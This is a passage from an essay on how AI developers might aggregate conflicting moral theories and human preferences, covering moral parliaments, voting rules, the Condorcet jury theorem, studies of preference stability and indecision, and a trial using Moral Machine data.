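Bargaining is meant to prevent such results. Newberry and Ord argue that it finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. For example, suppose two theories have equal credence, and one assigns three options values of 10, 5 and 1 while the other assigns them 1, 5 and 10. If the scales are comparable, the middle option has an expected choiceworthiness of 5, while each extreme has 5.5. Yet many people would choose the middle option, because each extreme is barely acceptable under one of the theories. Risk-averse delegates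 might also choose it if the alternative were an even lottery between the extremes.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner:

| Credence | View | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30% | The welfare of vertebrates matters | Linguine with clams |
| 10% | The welfare of all animals matters | Lentil curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is forbidden | Linguine or curry |

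Kira's favourite theory recommends the pork pie, and the linguine is the meal most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But they don't specify how the delegates would bargain, and this result is not obvious. The human-welfare delegates have 40 per cent of the votes and rank the curry last, because Kira would enjoy it least. They would gain nothing in this decision by agreeing to it, so the others would have to offer them something, such as votes on another question. A Condorcet rule would choose the linguine, provided that the view that counts all animals ranks clams above pork.

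The parliament also leads to inconsistent choices. With three equally weighted theories whose rankings form a cycle, it would favour A over B, B over C and C over A if it considered each pair separately. Considering all of a person's decisions at once would solve this, but nobody could do so in practice. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty either gives tiny chances of enormous value too much influence, is too timid about pursuing large gains, or leads to intransitive choices.

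### Should anyone draw lots over a moral question?

A lottery between citizens' preferred defaults can be fair because each citizen has a claim to influence the result. A moral theory has no such claim, so Jane owes nothing to T5. If she lets a maximal lottery decide at her original credences, she has a 1/7 chance of bombing a hospital.

Supporters of the lottery can say that every option in the cycle loses to some other option by a majority of Jane's credence, so any choice is open to a similar complaint. Before the draw, no alternative has a majority over the lottery. But Jane wants to do the right thing, and drawing lots doesn't help her find out what that is. Under a theory that values gambles at their expected value, a draw is never better than the theory's top-ranked option.

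Newberry and Ord are also uneasy about real lotteries, because the draw might select an option that almost every theory rejects. They suggest a trick that only an imaginary parliament could use, in which the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

Jane would lose the guarantee of a maximal lottery if she did the same here, working out the lottery and then taking the most likely option. She would be using a single-winner Condorcet rule, so she could violate Updating Consistency again. B and D are equally likely at her original credences, and B is more likely than D once she has more credence in T5. If she had broken the original tie in favour of D, the extra credence would again have moved her from D to B.

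With four or more options, someone who wants both Condorcet consistency and participation therefore has to choose by a random draw. Jason could avoid a draw by using minimax, because he has only three applicants. For Jane, a draw seems worse than the problem it solves. Violating Updating Consistency means that her choices at two different sets of credences are inconsistent with each other, whereas the draw could kill ten civilians even though most of her credence is in theories on which she should spare them.

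### Choices made in sequence

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had earlier defended following one's favourite theory, now thinks that every method that avoids comparing value across theories has a deeper fault. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson imagines someone with 50 per cent credence in each of two theories who is about to read a new argument. With numbers that fit his example, it will raise one theory to 60 per cent and lower the other to 40, and the person doesn't yet know which. The choice they will then face depends on the result:

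| Argument favours | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

With two options, the Borda count, maximal lotteries and every Condorcet-consistent rule choose the option preferred by the theory with 60 per cent of the credence, so the person goes up in either case. But if T1 is true, the argument has a 60 per cent chance of favouring T1, so the expected value of this plan on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for going down in both cases. The figures for T2 are the same, so before the argument arrives, the person's plan is worse according to both theories. Refusing to compare values across the theories does not avoid this problem, because the calculation involves no such comparison.

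One way to avoid this is to hold a single vote on complete plans before reading the argument. Both theories then rank "always go down" above "always go up", and the Borda count selects "always go down". Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the earlier moment special. This may matter less to a developer who has to settle a system's behaviour before release, because the developer must choose a complete plan then anyway.

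Gustafsson's argument also assumes that each theory measures value on a scale, since the figures 3.4 and 4 would otherwise be meaningless. It therefore doesn't directly affect theories that only rank options, for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend voting, but it does affect anyone who uses a voting rule because the theories measure value but lack a common unit.

Most people have some credence in theories that do more than rank options. Jane's T1, for example, counts the deaths under each of the four options (10, 30, 50 and 105), and a vote discards those numbers. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that some theories only divide actions into permissible and impermissible, and others treat certain values as incomparable or infinite. One could add structure that the simpler theories lack, reduce the richer ones to the structure that all the theories share, or combine similar theories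 first and then combine the results. Tarsney tentatively prefers the last approach as the least bad. A voting rule would then handle only part of the problem, and the final choice could depend on how the person grouped the theories.

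## Doubt about one's own values and whether majorities track a correct ordering

Condorcet also defended majority rule on the grounds that a majority is more likely than one person to be right. On this view, votes are evidence about a correct ordering of the options, much as several thermometer readings are evidence about one temperature. The rival view treats votes as claims that a group has to settle fairly, without assuming that any ordering is correct. A developer needs to know which view they hold, because it affects who should vote and how much each vote should count.

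### Votes as evidence

Suppose one of two options is better, and each voter independently picks it 60 per cent of the time. The majority is then right about 75 per cent of the time with 11 voters and about 98 per cent of the time with 101. More generally, by the Condorcet jury theorem, if every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

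With three or more options, the majorities can form a cycle, so they can't all be right. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that under a simple noise model the most likely true ordering is the Kemeny ranking. The model assumes that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that all errors are independent. If an ordering contradicts k of the N judgements, the probability of getting those votes when that ordering is true is

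p^(N − k) × (1 − p)^k

Each extra contradiction between an ordering and the votes multiplies the probability of the votes under that ordering by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1. The ordering with the fewest contradictions therefore makes the votes most probable, and the Kemeny rule chooses that ordering.

This justifies a Condorcet-consistent rule without appealing to fairness. But the most likely ordering need not start with the option most likely to be best. In the first section's five-person example, the Kemeny ranking is kindness, honesty, autonomy, with 4 contradictions. The two orderings that start with honesty have 5 and 6, while the other ordering that starts with kindness has 9. If all six orderings were equally likely beforehand and each judgement is right 55 per cent of the time, honesty has a 44 per cent chance of being the best value and kindness has a 40 per cent chance. If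 each judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, kindness leads by 62 per cent to 37. Young also showed that when voters are barely better than chance, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best. Someone who wants the truth about a very hard moral question therefore has a reason to prefer Borda.

Majorities can also be very unreliable when the jury theorem's assumptions are false. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Shared errors are a subtler problem. Suppose a fifth of all questions contain a misleading detail that cuts everyone's accuracy to 40 per cent, while accuracy on the rest is 65 per cent. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of 101 is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding voters doesn't help. Annotators who follow the same instructions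 or come from the same country could easily share errors.

There may also be no correct ordering to find, and large surveys offer a rough check. If 1,000 people each had an independent 60 per cent chance of ranking two values correctly, about 600 would agree, and a split of 510 to 490 would almost never happen. A split that close suggests that people are barely better than chance, that they share errors, or that they aren't all estimating the same thing.

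### Votes as claims

Gabriel (2020) takes the fairness view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, arguing that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Conditions such as Pareto and independence of clones suit this view because, as Dai and Fleisig point out, they let us assess a voting rule without any ground truth.

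Alignment proposals justify aggregation in different ways. Standard reward modelling treats disagreement as noise around a single truth. Conitzer and colleagues appeal to accuracy for questions of fact and to fairness for the broader question of whose input counts, which seems the right division. Weighting moral theories by credence is an attempt to find the truth, but the jury theorem doesn't support it, because the theories aren't independent sources of evidence.

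The two justifications conflict over whether votes should count equally. If voters differ in accuracy and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine their votes on two options is to give each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five people who are right 60 per cent of the time. Conitzer and colleagues mention weighted voting as a possibility for AI because some evaluators have more experience than others. Weighting makes sense for checking medical facts, but in a dispute over values someone has to decide whose values are more accurate, and the people given less weight may reasonably refuse to accept the result.

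Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 article that crowdsourcing, RLHF and written constitutions all lack sufficient evidence and political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary by the research group MINT. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Baum and Steingrüber (2025) also distinguish arguments based on good outcomes from arguments based on legitimacy. According to CERTAIN, a research centre, they conclude that neither rule by experts nor pure democracy is enough, and propose combining expert judgement, public input and institutional safeguards.

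### Asking the same people again

Both justifications assume that a vote reflects what the voter thinks. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same moral questions up to ten times. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given details such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared in every session over two weeks. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and details to make the repeats harder to spot.

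Their second, larger study analysed 52 people. On three easy cases, participants made their usual choice more than 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial cases they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time, and only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any case. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since on the controversial cases people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. They changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal priority.

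These figures also help test whether disagreement is noise. In one controversial case, 53 per cent of all answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other. If everyone held the same view and differed only through momentary noise, each person's own answers would have split in about the same way, and the answer each person gave most often would have made up roughly 60 per cent of their total. It made up 86 per cent, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly settled views. Some of those views could still be mistaken, but asking more people would average the mistakes away only if they fell evenly on both sides.

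Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Over the sessions, some came to rely on fewer details, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each. Models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, depending on the method.

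A person who comes to rely on fewer details may have worked out what matters to them, or may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues say that a developer should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from the person's choices alone. Both studies used hypothetical cases and members of the public, so the choices of doctors or patients might be more stable.

Wavering affects a majority's choice less than an individual's. If everyone departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time, a 60 per cent majority falls to about 57 per cent and still wins in a large sample. But as with prediction errors, a narrow majority can lose if its members waver more than the minority does. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating questions. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give it at least twice in three attempts about 95 per cent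 of the time, if the lapses are independent.

### When a coin-flip looks like a conviction

A person may also have no settled preference to report. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a vote between two options, which we can call kindness and honesty. When 16 people have to choose, kindness wins 10 to 6. When they may also answer "undecided", honesty leads 5 to 4, with 7 people undecided.

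Six of the ten votes for kindness therefore came from people who would rather not have chosen, but a dataset of forced comparisons records all ten the same way. The votes don't show whether those six people were flipping coins or had a slight but real preference for kindness. If they were flipping coins, honesty should probably win by 5 to 4. If they had a real preference, the original result was right.

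McElfresh and colleagues tested whether undecided people choose at random. They gave two groups 15 choices about who should receive a kidney, and let only one group answer that a coin flip should decide.

| How the votes are counted | Patient most people favoured | Other patient | Favoured patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin-flips allowed, then discarded | 581 | 74 | 89% |
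| Coin-flips allowed, then split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

People chose the coin 275 times out of 930. Neither way of handling those answers reproduced the result obtained when people were forced to choose a patient, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin-flip would have picked the favoured patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to choose. Many of them leaned towards one patient but did not want to act on that preference.

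In one case, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose between them, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A system trained on the forced choices would learn to deny someone a kidney over one extra drink a week, which most of those people would not endorse.

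In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several possible reasons for indecision, such as the patients being too similar or both being too deserving to turn away. No single reason fitted everyone, so survey researchers can't interpret every coin-flip the same way and would have to ask people why they are undecided.

Replacing human annotators with AI judges could hide indecision altogether. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models from 2024 and 2025 to choose who should get a kidney, and found that the models rarely chose to flip a coin even when they could. Training smaller models on people's answers made them undecided more often, but more than 60 per cent of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also made a choice in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had not.

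### Letting voters leave comparisons open

The simplest response is to accept ties and incomplete rankings, which pairwise majority rules handle well. Discarding a tie or splitting it equally leaves the margin in votes unchanged, so the winner is the same. In the table, the favoured patient leads by 507 votes either way. A Bradley–Terry reward model is more sensitive to this choice. Fitted to those totals as a single contest, it would put the favoured patient ahead by about 2.1 points if the developer discarded the ties and 1.2 if they split them.

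Open comparisons create a new problem of how few votes should be enough to win. If 30 people prefer x, 20 prefer y and 950 are undecided, x beats y with the support of 3 per cent of the group. That is fine if the 950 don't mind either way, but harder to defend if they are torn between two serious wrongs.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that being torn between options is different from being indifferent. Any small improvement to one option is enough to settle an indifferent person's choice, but someone torn between two patients may stay undecided even if one of them would gain an extra year of life. Eckersley thinks that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should represent this kind of doubt in their objectives, and describes two ways to do so.

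One option is a partial ordering, which leaves some comparisons open. Three principles might require honesty to rank above autonomy, autonomy above kindness, and kindness above honesty. Leaving only the last comparison open doesn't work, because the first two imply that honesty ranks above kindness, so at least two comparisons have to stay open.

The other way is to assign probabilities to complete orderings. Every ordering violates at least one of the three requirements, so the probabilities of violating each requirement add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/3 or more. With a cycle of n requirements, at least one must be 1/n or more. Eckersley's examples are ethical principles about future populations, but the same arithmetic applies to a majority cycle.

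An uncertain system still has to act. Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asking a human. This suits an assistant whose answer affects only the user, who can say what they want. It works less well when the people to ask are the ones who disagree, or when there's no time to ask. Refusing to answer is also a choice, and it may be the one that most voters ranked last.

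### Discussing first, or agreeing on norms

Another response is to let people deliberate before they vote, as the Habermas Machine does. This could turn vague leanings into considered views, and it may reveal that people understood the options differently. But it can undermine the jury theorem, since one persuasive but mistaken speaker can lead everyone into the same error. The case for deliberation is stronger if the aim is a settlement that people can accept, because they have at least heard the reasons for it.

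A more radical response is to stop aggregating preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deny that preferences adequately represent human values. They would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have all its stakeholders negotiate those standards. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) similarly propose that AI systems should follow principles that come from fair processes. They criticise the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless as incomplete because it gives too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many settings.

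An advantage of these proposals is that people who disagree about polygyny might still agree that an assistant should describe the practice accurately and not preach. But Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, notes that in a substantial share of preference-labelling data, the principles either conflict or favour neither response, so somebody still has to judge how to apply them. Negotiations can also fail. If every party has to agree, each one has a veto, and otherwise the negotiators need a voting rule. Agreed norms may reduce the number of votes, but they are unlikely to make voting unnecessary.

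### Who votes, on what, and by which rule

Every voting rule takes the list of voters as given. In the earlier vote on medical questions, answering with warnings beat answering freely by 55 to 45. If the developer had also surveyed 20 doctors who all preferred free answers, free answers would have won by 65 to 55. The properties of ranked pairs and Borda don't determine whether the developer should include the doctors.

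The researcher Seth Baum calls this the question of standing, meaning whose views count. Baum separates it from measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that designers have to settle all three in advance rather than leave them to the AI system, because any method the system used to work out whose views count would already depend on an answer to that question.

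In deciding whose views should count, Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system affects. Since surveying all of them is impossible, the paper suggests using a representative sample, elected representatives or delegated votes. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. Starting with those affected fits the fairness view, which holds that being affected gives someone a claim to a say. A developer who wanted only accurate answers would instead choose informed and independent voters, whether or not the decision affected them.

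Someone must similarly decide which options to list, because voters can't choose a principle that nobody has proposed. Letting participants add their own helps, but they can then add near-copies of existing options.

Voting on the voting rule may just repeat the original dispute. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, instant runoff elects A, ranked pairs elects B and Borda elects C. If the voters know this and care only about the result, they will rank each rule as they rank the option it elects. A majority then prefers instant runoff to ranked pairs, another prefers ranked pairs to Borda, and another prefers Borda to instant runoff, so majority preferences over the rules form the same cycle as those over the options. Choosing the rule before anyone knows the options would prevent this, because people would have to judge the rules by their general properties. Someone would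 still have to decide how to make that choice.

### A trial with self-driving cars

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried MacAskill's Borda proposal on a whole society's moral views. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, and kept the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 of their dilemmas. They then:

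1. wrote down six principles, such as saving the most human lives, saving the most years of life and protecting people who cross the road legally;
2. counted how often each respondent's choices fitted each principle, and treated the results as that person's credences;
3. averaged the credences and divided the 100 seats of an imaginary parliament between the principles in proportion;
4. had the parliament vote on each dilemma by majority, by Borda count and by following the largest party.

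Borda appeared to respect more principles on average, but the number varied by about one principle in six from case to case. Kuilman and colleagues say it would be misleading to conclude that Borda is better.

The trial couldn't have settled the dispute between Borda and Condorcet methods because each dilemma had only two options. With two options, Borda scores could differ from a simple majority count only in how they treated principles that favoured neither side. A Condorcet rule that ignored those abstentions would have made the same choice as Borda every time.

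The credences are also doubtful. Someone who saves five people crossing legally instead of one crossing on a red light adds to the score of at least two utilitarian principles and the legal one, whatever their reason. The survey's forced choices don't reveal who would have preferred a coin-flip. Virtue ethics got no seats because Kuilman and colleagues found it too hard to express as a formal rule. A respondent who reasons that way could therefore only add to the votes of principles they may reject.
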